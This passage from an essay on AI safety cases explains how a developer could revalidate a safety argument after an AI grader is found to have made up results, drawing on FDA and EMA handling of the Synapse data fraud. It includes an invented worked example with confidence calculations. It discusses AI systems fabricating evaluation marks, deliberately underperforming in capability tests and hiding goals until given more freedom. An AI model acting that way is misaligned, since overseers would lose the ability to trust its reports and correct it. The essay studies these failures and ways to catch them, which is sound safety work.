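Some critics wanted FDA to assess only applications directly linked to the misconduct. FDA refused because, when it had found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it usually went on to find them in others from the same company. It accepts a narrow scope if, for example, one person was wholly responsible and could have affected only a few applications. That is a useful test for AI too. A developer who wants to limit the investigation to one evaluation should be able to show, from access records, that the AI could not have affected the others.

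FDA also restricts how a company may replace false data. If it finds fraudulent data in an application, it ordinarily withdraws or refuses approval even if the company offers new data as an amendment. The company must submit a new application, certified by a top executive, that identifies the false parts of the old one. FDA ordinarily applies this rule even if the false data came from a minor study.

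EMA was more lenient when it kept the medicines for which Synapse had run only pilot studies. The difference makes some sense, because FDA's rule targets companies that submitted fraudulent data, whereas Synapse's customers may themselves have been deceived. When an outside contractor is to blame, FDA considers whether the company knew or should have known, but it treats the actions of a company's own employees and agents as the company's. By that reasoning, a developer whose own model falsified a test is in a worse position than one that bought a faulty grader.

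FDA can continue its review if a product is medically necessary or has only one supplier, but the policy remains in force during that review. FDA has also taken a middle course with approved products. Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse's Clinical Trials 'Unacceptable'* reports that after EMA's decision on Synapse, FDA lowered the rating of several generics, and that their makers must repeat the studies before the drugs can again be recognized as therapeutically equivalent.

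### Where the comparison with AI fails

The developer has to remove a discredited AI's access before deciding anything else, because the AI may still be working for the people investigating it. The developer also has to consider whether the product itself is affected, as well as the evidence about it. Unlike a dishonest laboratory, which can't change the tablets it tests, the AI may have written a deployed model's training data, or may be the deployed model.

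Companies also knew how to get a suspended medicine back on the market, because a bioequivalence study is a standard test with fixed limits. For some claims about AI, such as the claim that a model isn't scheming, nobody knows what evidence would be enough, so an instruction to "provide alternative data" may be impossible to follow.

An absence of reported harm is even less reassuring for a new AI model than for a generic drug. A generic contains a substance with a long record of use, and weak evidence about it usually puts patients at risk one at a time. A new AI model has no such record, and the top claim in the example concerns a single event that causes at least 1,000 deaths.

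EMA's timetable would also be too slow. The Synapse case took about eleven months from the Spanish request to the binding decision. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, so temporarily suspending a model is much easier than suspending a medicine. But if the developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

Lastly, an AI developer often writes its own safety case, decides whether the case is good enough and loses money if it isn't, whereas EMA does not sell medicines.

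### Suspend, restrict or continue

The developer can suspend the system, restrict its use, or, if the remaining evidence leaves a margin of safety, let it continue. The advice below extends the medical rules and established safety engineering, and nobody has tested it on an AI system.

Suspension is the only one of the three options that doesn't require a new argument that the system is safe to use. It is the best choice when the top claim concerns a catastrophe and a necessary claim has lost all its support, as claim B did when the developer rejected grader G's marks. It also gives investigators time to find out how far the problem extends.

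But suspension can also create risks. If the model screens a hospital's network for attacks, switching it off leaves the hospital exposed. Customers may move to an older model from the same developer, which grader G may also have helped to approve. Automatic suspension could also discourage people from reporting problems. A critic of FDA's policy objected that a company that discovers its own fraud has no incentive to report it if it thinks FDA is unlikely to find it. FDA agreed that the issue was important but left it to other policies. A developer can reduce the problem by protecting staff who report faults and by keeping records that outsiders can inspect, which makes it riskier to hide a fault.

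Restricting the service keeps some of its benefits. The developer in the example could close free accounts, admit only vetted companies and block questions about biology and hacking. Relying on these restrictions requires a new safety argument, with evidence that the vetting and the block work and that customers can't pass their access to someone else. If G labelled the messages used to train the traffic monitor, the developer can't rely on that monitor to enforce the block. Restrictions are most useful when the developer has prepared and tested them in advance.

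Relying on a margin of safety to continue requires the strongest evidence. Kelly and McDermid describe a margin as a "crumple zone", where a result exceeds the requirement by enough to absorb later damage. This works if people know roughly how large the damage could be. In one of their diagrams, the limit on a system's probability of failure is 10⁻³ and the fault-tree estimate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, almost eight times better. Yet they treat the general safety claim as having failed when experience contradicts the component data behind the estimate, presumably because nobody yet knows how wrong the estimate is. A margin that a discredited AI reported is useless for the same reason, since an invented number can be wrong by any amount.

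The margin must therefore come from clean evidence, and there must be enough of it. Suppose the red line for claim A is a 10% success rate, and outside testers ask the model 100 new questions. If it answers 3 correctly, they can be 95% confident that its true rate on such questions is below about 7.6%, which leaves a small margin. If they ask only 30 questions and it answers 1 correctly, the observed rate is almost the same, but the upper limit is about 15%, which leaves no margin. Even the better result supports only claim A, so claim B still needs its own clean evidence.

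If a system has to keep running because people depend on it, the developer should treat it like a critical medicine. The affected claims stay unsupported, and a separate document states why stopping would be worse, what evidence is due and when permission to continue ends. That permission should lapse automatically if the evidence doesn't arrive. Accepting the defeater as a residual risk would be less honest, because the claims would then count as true again under the rules of Assurance 2.0.

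### Who should decide

In the Synapse case, an EMA committee judged the evidence, the European Commission issued the binding decision, and national authorities judged which medicines their patients couldn't do without. Separating these roles makes it harder for a company's commercial need to influence the assessment of its evidence.

An AI developer can copy part of this arrangement. Any senior safety engineer on duty should be able to suspend the system immediately, because a mistaken suspension is usually easy to reverse. Lifting the suspension should require approval from a board that includes people from outside the company and excludes whoever built the model, approved the source or wrote the affected part of the safety case. Where a government has authority over the system, it should receive the evidence at the same time as the board. Decision-makers should read the underlying reports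 or human-written summaries, because an AI summary could bring the discredited source back into the process.

The developer may need to warn others too. FDA considers whether the source of false data has also supplied other applications. If grader G is a commercial product, other developers may have used it in their own safety cases, and they can't start investigating until someone tells them. FDA names the companies under its policy in a public *Application Integrity Policy List*. When an unaffected company cites data from a listed company in an application, FDA generally expects the unaffected company to replace those data or have them audited and validated.

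### Repairing the argument

Kelly and McDermid ask whether the engineer can repair a damaged safety argument by weakening what it has to show, restricting the context in which it applies, or finding additional evidence. They also mention changing the system. For example, if the claim "no single fault can cause an accident" has lost its support, engineers might add a backup component.

| Repair | Example for the AI model | Main danger |
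|---|---|---|
| Weaken the claim | Replace "the model can't guide a novice" with "the model gives a novice little more help than a search engine" | The weaker claim may not justify the decision to release |
| Narrow the context | Replace "anyone with a free account" with "vetted companies" | The real use may drift outside the new limits |
| Obtain new evidence | Have people rerun and mark the cyber evaluation | The new test may share the old one's faults |
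| Change the system | Retrain the model to remove dangerous knowledge | Earlier tests no longer describe the model |

The engineer starts at the highest damaged claim and works down to the evidence, as in the reactor example, so that the developer knows what it needs to show before anyone collects evidence for it. The opposite order can waste a lot of effort. Suppose people spend a month marking answers to restore claim A exactly as it was, and the board then decides to serve only vetted companies under a different argument. Even if the marks are accurate, the new argument may not need them.

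When a claim is weakened, someone has to check again whether it supports the claim above it. The developer can't leave the top claim unchanged just because the diagram still connects it to the weakened one. If the top claim also becomes weaker, the people who approved the release must decide whether they would have approved it on that basis.

Any repair to the argument can damage another part of it, so Kelly and McDermid treat each repair as a new change and trace its effects too. Even limiting the model to vetted companies could weaken other parts of the case. The original case assumes that a year of better prompting and tooling won't add more capability than a stated buffer allows. Companies with skilled engineers may build much better tools than people with free accounts, so the buffer may now be too small. The monitoring may also be less accurate on company traffic if the developer tested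 it only on messages from free users. Making the argument consistent again may take several rounds of tracing and repair.

During repair, as during tracing, the engineer should record every "not affected" decision, preferably with a reason that shows what would reopen it. If a new access log turns up, a later reviewer can easily recheck "Not affected, because G had no access to the red-team files", but would have nothing to check if the entry were only "Not affected".

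### Who may produce replacement evidence

The EMA required data from a source other than Synapse and did not accept Synapse's reanalysis. An AI developer should likewise revalidate without using the discredited AI, anything it trained or approved, or closely related models, which may make the same errors. People who depended on the AI's work have an interest in finding it sound, so they can explain how they used it but shouldn't judge it.

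FDA's advice on outside consultants is useful here. The consultants should know the product, have suitable training, and have had no part in the wrongful acts or in the activities they are auditing. FDA doesn't rule out a team from a remote part of the same corporation, but it generally prefers people with no connection to the company, because even the appearance of bias is a problem. It also wants to receive the consultants' reports at the same time as the company, which prevents the company from editing or withholding them.

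The FDA does not accept a consultant's findings without investigating further. One commenter on the policy described a consultant who had failed to uncover false statements or fraud. An AI developer should plant some faults for outside testers to find, and have a second group repeat part of the testers' work.

Other AI systems, and even the suspect AI, can still point out possible mistakes for people to check. But a new test that the suspect AI designed doesn't count as replacement evidence.

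### When the work is complete

FDA stops applying the policy to a company only after the company has carried out a credible internal review with a qualified outside consultant, put a corrective plan into effect, and withdrawn questionable applications where necessary. FDA's investigators must confirm the review and the plan. An inspection should find positive evidence that the data are reliable, such as effective controls and supporting documents, and not just an absence of new scandals.

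For an AI safety case, a reasonable set of conditions would be:

1. Every item within the defeater's scope has a recorded outcome: cleared, replaced or removed.
2. Nobody has an unanswered doubt about any claim that the top claim needs, and people have replaced any refutation that relied on the source.
3. Each of those claims has enough support without taking the source's word for anything.
4. People have traced the effects of every repair, including the restrictions.
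5. The developer has found the cause of the failure and corrected it, or continues to exclude the source and anything likely to share the fault.
6. Outside reviewers with access to the raw records have checked the result and tried to find what the investigation missed.
7. The board has decided what use the new case permits.

Meeting these conditions restores the safety case, but the source remains discredited. A developer can finish the work by replacing everything grader G did, even if it never finds out why G made up its marks. Trusting G again is a separate decision and needs its own evidence. When FDA decides whether to trust a company again, it will not lift the policy from only some of the company's applications, because the policy concerns the integrity of the company. In the letter lifting the policy, FDA also warns that resuming scientific review does not mean approving whatever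 it may find later.

The developer can restore individual claims before the top claim, as their evidence arrives. If clean evidence supports claim A in June and claim B in August, the developer can restore A in June but has to wait for both before restoring the top claim.

### Signs of a patched case

Some repairs make a safety case look complete without restoring the missing support. The clearest sign is a new report in place of the old one, with no mention that the old one was false. To prevent this, FDA demands a new application in which the applicant identifies the false parts. Reviewers should ask for the version of the case from before the discovery and compare it with the new one.

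They should also look closely at claims that have changed from necessary to optional. EMA could accept that some Synapse studies were unnecessary because they were already unnecessary under its rules. A developer who first describes the cyber evaluation as "supplementary" the week after its marks prove false needs a much better explanation.

Other warning signs are a long list of newly accepted residual risks, temporary permissions that someone keeps renewing, and restrictions that stop almost nobody from doing what they did before. A case may also argue that the source was probably honest, for example because earlier audits were clean, when it needs evidence about the model.

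A revalidation in which every claim survives is also suspicious. In EMA's four reviews, most of the products lacked adequate support once the laboratory's data were excluded. A developer that had planned for such a failure could lose less, and discrediting an AI that worked on only one minor evaluation might do little damage. But if the AI contributed to much of the safety case and the developer reports a week later that every claim still stands, reviewers should ask to see the independent evidence for each one.

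## A complete revalidation worked through

This example, including its numbers, is invented and is separate from the example of grader G. A developer has released model B to the public through an API, where B can browse the web, run code and work unattended for hours. An older model, A, did some of the work behind B's safety case. Investigators prove that A made up results on an unrelated project. They have found nothing false in A's work on B, so for B's safety case this is suspicion without proof.

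The top claim is that general release of B poses no unacceptable risk. It depends on all three claims in the table. Task T is to plan a complete break-in to a well-defended company network.

| Claim | Evidence | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| C1: B can't do harmful task T | E1: tests that A built and ran. E2: an outside institute's tests. | Either |
| C2: B has no hidden goals | E3: A's audit of B's behaviour. E4: a study by human researchers, using labels that A wrote. | Either |
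| C3: access limits bound the damage | E5: a contractor's attempts to get past the limits. E6: a short script by A, which checks that the live service uses the limits the contractor tested. | Both |

The safety case also contains a defeater, a reviewer's objection that B might have underperformed on purpose in E1 and E2. The developer marked it as refuted after A read B's reasoning from both sets of tests and reported no sign of deliberate underperformance.

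Bloomfield and colleagues would probably object to the word "either". They normally require all the alternative arguments for a claim, because otherwise a developer could finish one and never develop the others. Their software offers an either/or step, but the author has to choose it explicitly. Here, the developer chose it before B's release.

### First pass: removing A's work

Bloomfield and colleagues explain their status rules as two passes. The first determines which claims have support, ignoring defeaters, and the second applies the defeaters. A revalidation can follow the same order, provided nobody acts on the result of the first pass alone.

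An engineer records a doubt about everything A produced for B's safety case and removes every support set that contains any of it. E2 still supports C1, because the institute wrote and marked its own tests, and its access records show that A never saw them.

C2 unexpectedly loses both its evidence items. In E4, researchers trained a detector on 2,000 statements labelled honest or deceptive, ran it on B's conversations and found no deception. Only people's names appear on the study, but A wrote the labels. If those labels were wrong, the detector learned to look for the wrong thing.

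Kelly and McDermid recommend basing alternative arguments on independent forms of evidence, so that a single fault is less likely to undermine both. The methods behind E3 and E4 both depended on material from A, although they seem to follow this advice because an audit and a trained detector are quite different.

C3 has to wait. E5 is sound, but without E6 nobody knows whether the live service uses the limits that the contractor tested.

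| Claim | Left without A's work | Status after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | E2 | Supported |
| C2 | Nothing | Unsupported |
| C3 | E5, which is not enough alone | Unsupported until people rewrite E6 |
| Top claim | C1 only | Unsupported |

### Second pass: reopening the defeater

A also wrote the refutation of the underperformance defeater. Without that refutation, the defeater is an open doubt again. It applies to E2 as well as E1, because a model that hid its ability would have fooled the institute's testers even though they did nothing wrong. C1 therefore becomes unsupported.

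The engineer checks whether the doubt also applies to E5. It doesn't, because the contractor's own staff attacked the limits without using B. The engineer records that reason beside the "no impact" decision.

| Claim | What changed | Status after the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | An open doubt now affects E2 | Unsupported |
| C2 | Nothing | Unsupported |
| C3 | Nothing | Unsupported until people rewrite E6 |
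| Top claim | No supported claims remain | Unsupported |

None of the three claims has adequate support now, although nobody has found anything wrong with B. The developer suspends the general release.

E6 is the first item to replace, because all four of the top claim's original support sets contain it and the work takes an afternoon. An engineer writes a new script without looking at A's, confirms that it catches several deliberately wrong settings, and runs it on the service's configuration. The settings match those the contractor tested, so C3 is supported again. In Assurance 2.0, the engineer can mark the doubt about E6 as "addressed", which keeps the doubt in the safety case as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues advise adding a description of the original problem and its solution.

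### Refuting the defeater afresh

People now have to find out whether B was hiding an ability. They can't argue that B has no reason to hide anything, because that would assume C2, which is unsupported.

Instead, they train copies of B on a few worked examples of T. They expect a model with a hidden ability to recover it quickly and a model without the ability to improve slowly. The copies improve slowly. To check how reliable this test is, the team also runs it on 50 models that other engineers have deliberately trained to hide an ability, and it exposes 45. The reviewers accept this as a refutation, so E2 again supports C1.

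The refutation depends on the assumption that B would hide an ability in much the same way as the 50 models did. The developer records this assumption, as Gohar and colleagues recommend, because a new finding about how models hide abilities would be a reason to reopen the defeater.

### Confidence in C1

The developer requires 95% confidence in C1, or odds of 19 to 1. Before the tests, it gave C1 even odds. It assigned E1 a likelihood ratio of 19 and E2 a likelihood ratio of 9 and treated them as independent, so the combined odds were 171 to 1.

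Investigators guess that q, the chance that A was compromised, is 0.5. This lowers the value of E1 from 19 to about 1.9.

| Evidence counted | Odds in favour of C1 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2, before the discovery | 171 to 1 | 99.4% |
| E1 discounted at q = 0.5, and E2 | 16.7 to 1 | 94.4% |
| E2 alone | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| E2 and a human rerun of E1 | 45 to 1 | 97.8% |

These figures show that the original safety case was wrong to state that either E1 or E2 was enough for C1. E1 alone would barely have met the 95% requirement, and E2 alone would never have met it. Nobody noticed the mistake while both were present. C1's status in the first table therefore meant only that some support remained.

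Bloomfield and colleagues accept approximate confidence figures as a guide to where work is needed while doubts are still open. The developer could therefore have calculated the 90% on the first day and commissioned the rerun while others investigated the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors mainly review the developer's work but may also commission independent and diverse analyses.

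For the rerun, people write new questions and mark the answers themselves. They have time for far fewer questions than A used, so a favourable result is worth only 5 to 1. Together with E2, it meets the requirement if the two are independent.

### What would change the conclusions

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone. The first three rows treat the defeater's refutation as certain.

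| Assumption | Value used | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| q for A's tests of T | 0.5 | Below about 0.43, C1 reaches 95% without a rerun |
| q for A's work on C2 | 0.5 | C2 can't reach 95% unless q is below about 0.05 |
| Chance that the rerun wrongly clears B when the institute has done so | 16% | Above about 38%, C1 falls below 95% |
| Share of hidden abilities that the training test exposes | 90% | Below about 77%, C1 falls below 95% |

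Confidence in C1 from the discounted E1 and E2 would be 96.3% at q = 0.3 and 92.5% at q = 0.7. The investigators can't tell 0.4 from 0.5, yet the rerun is required at 0.5 and not at 0.4. A developer that wants B back on sale would be tempted to argue for 0.4. It is better to do the rerun, because C1 then no longer depends on E1 or on q.

C2 is much less sensitive to q. Both its evidence items depended on A. If a compromised A would have made both come out favourably, together they can multiply the odds on C2 by at most 1/q. At q = 0.5, that takes even odds to 2 to 1, or 67% confidence, even if A's work was otherwise perfect. Nobody who has just caught A making up results could credibly put q below 0.05. C3 doesn't depend on q at all now that people have replaced E6.

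The wrong formula can also reverse the decision. The formula for diverse subclaims multiplies together the doubts about them, and *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives the same formula for two arguments that would each fully establish a claim if certain. The discounted E1 alone raises C1 from 50% to 65%, and E2 alone raises it to 90%. Entering 65% and 90% in the formula gives 96.5%, which would seem to make the rerun unnecessary.

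But the formula uses 0 for an argument that deserves no confidence, whereas a worthless report would leave C1 at its starting figure of 50%. Entering 50% for such a report wrongly counts that starting figure as support from the report. With 90% for E2, the formula then gives exactly 95%, so C1 would appear to reach the required level even though the report added no information.

**Shared faults in the two tests.** *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) defines two arguments as independent when the product of their separate effects equals their joint effect, and as approximately independent when the difference is within a chosen threshold. For C1, the 95% requirement sets the threshold. The separate effects of E2 and the rerun multiply to 45, and their joint effect can fall as low as 19 before the conclusion changes.

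A formula given by Barrett and colleagues shows what this means for the rerun. If R is a favourable rerun, then

P(C1 | E2 and R) = P(C1 | E2) × P(R | C1 and E2) / P(R | E2)

A favourable rerun therefore adds most when it would have been surprising after E2 alone, but not if C1 were true. Suppose the rerun comes out in favour 80% of the time if C1 is true and 16% of the time if it is false, which gives the ratio of 5. After E2, the chance of a favourable rerun is

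0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.736

Confidence in C1 is then 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.736, or 97.8%.

Now suppose both teams took their questions from the same public list of network weaknesses. If B can do T by a method missing from the list, both teams may wrongly clear it. If the rerun repeats the institute's mistake half the time, 0.16 becomes 0.5 and confidence drops to 93.5%. If it repeats the mistake 80% of the time, the rerun adds nothing and confidence stays at 90%. The developer should therefore compare the two sets of questions before relying on the 97.8%.

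**The defeater again.** Deliberate underperformance is a fault that E2 and the rerun would certainly share, so the 97.8% depends heavily on the new refutation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B, if it could do T, would hide this in every ordinary test. The training test exposes nine in ten hidden abilities, which leaves a 1% chance that B would hide the ability and escape detection. To this, the developer adds the chance that B would not hide the ability but both tests would miss it anyway. With E2 favourable 90% of the time if C1 is true and 10% if it is false, the odds are

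(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.16) = 29.5

Confidence in C1 is therefore about 96.7%. If the training test exposed only half of hidden abilities, it would be 91.8%.

The 10% is a guess about B's motives, which are the subject of C2. Someone who takes the loss of C2 more seriously might guess 30%, which would put confidence in C1 at 94.6%, just below the requirement. Doubt about whether B has hidden goals also weakens the evidence about what B can do, even though the diagram shows C1 and C2 as separate claims.

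Small problems can also add up. If the starting guess is 10% and the rerun wrongly clears B in 30% of the cases where the institute has also wrongly cleared it, confidence is 95.1%, which leaves almost no margin. The developer accepts C1 at 96.7% but records that it would reopen the decision if its estimate of either risk rose.

### Why C2 stays unsupported

One way to repair C2 would be to have people relabel the 2,000 statements in E4 and retrain the detector. Two specialists separately relabel a sample of 200 and disagree about 60 of them. A's labels had looked reliable because A applied them consistently, but the specialists can't say which labels are right. The study was probably weaker than everyone thought, even apart from A's misconduct.

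Better labels would not be enough either. A detector is only an indirect test, so the developer could spend months on a new one and still not know how strong a clean result is as evidence against hidden goals.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between knowingly failing to align a model and failing while believing the work has succeeded. Leaving C2 unsupported at least makes it clear that the developer doesn't know whether C2 is true. Replacing E4 with a quick study that nobody can interpret would hide that again.

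### Narrowing the top claim

Since C2 can't be restored soon, the developer looks for a use of B that doesn't need it. Barrett and colleagues describe the underlying choice. A developer can make a strong safety claim with less confidence in the argument for it, or a weaker claim with more. Here the weaker claim is:

"For 90 days, use of B by twenty vetted companies, to answer questions about their own documents, poses no unacceptable risk."

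B will not be able to access the web, run code or remember previous sessions. An employee must read each answer before anyone acts on it, and nobody may use B's output to control a live system.

The original claim needed C2 because B worked unattended and, if it had a hidden goal, could have done damage gradually through thousands of ordinary-looking actions. The narrowed claim replaces C2 with a new claim, C4, that under these restrictions B could not cause severe harm even if it had hidden goals. This is a small control argument and needs its own evidence.

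Before collecting any evidence, the team enters C1, C3 and C4 as temporary assumptions and checks whether the narrowed claim follows from them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest temporary assumptions for this kind of exploration. The check takes very little effort and could save the team weeks of collecting evidence for an argument that doesn't work.

For C4, a separate team plants 60 harmful answers among 2,000 ordinary ones. The employees catch 57, so the developer can't claim that they will catch every one. C4 holds only if a missed answer can't cause severe harm, which is why the rule about live systems matters. The contractor confirms that companies can't get round that rule through the service itself, and the developer writes the rule into their contracts.

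C1 is still necessary, because an employee or a thief with a stolen password could ask B to plan a break-in and then carry it out by hand. The institute tested B with more tools than B will have now, so E2 still applies. C3 needs more work because the restrictions changed the settings. The contractor repeats E5 on the new settings, and engineers run the new E6 on the service the companies will use.

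| Claim | Evidence now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | E2, the human rerun and the new refutation | Supported, at about 96.7% |
| C2 | None | Unsupported |
| C3 | E5 repeated and E6 rewritten | Supported |
| C4 | The planted answers and the contractor's check | Supported |
| Original top claim | C2 is missing | Unsupported |
| Narrowed top claim | C1, C3 and C4 | Supported for 90 days |

Confidence in the narrowed top claim is lower than in any of the claims beneath it. If confidence in C3 and C4 is 95% each and the three supporting claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is about 87%. That would be far too low for the original release. The board accepts it for the restricted use because a mistake would do much less harm and the developer can switch off the service within minutes, though a different board could reasonably refuse.

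### What 90 days without an incident would show

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar way of starting small in aviation. On the first day, a new aircraft type needs only enough assurance for the first few months and the first few aircraft, not for the whole fleet's lifetime. Experience can then justify wider use.

They also explain why this works better for aircraft than it would for B. If a system runs for some time without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another equally long period without failure is only about 50%. If there was already 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, the same record makes it likely to run ten times as long without a critical failure. An aircraft maker gets that confidence from its design work. The developer has no comparable grounds for confidence about hidden goals, and a model waiting for more freedom would behave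 well during the 90 days anyway.

If the 90 days pass without an incident, the board can use the record to judge how well the employees' checks work and to decide whether to renew the permission, but not to restore C2 or return B to general release.
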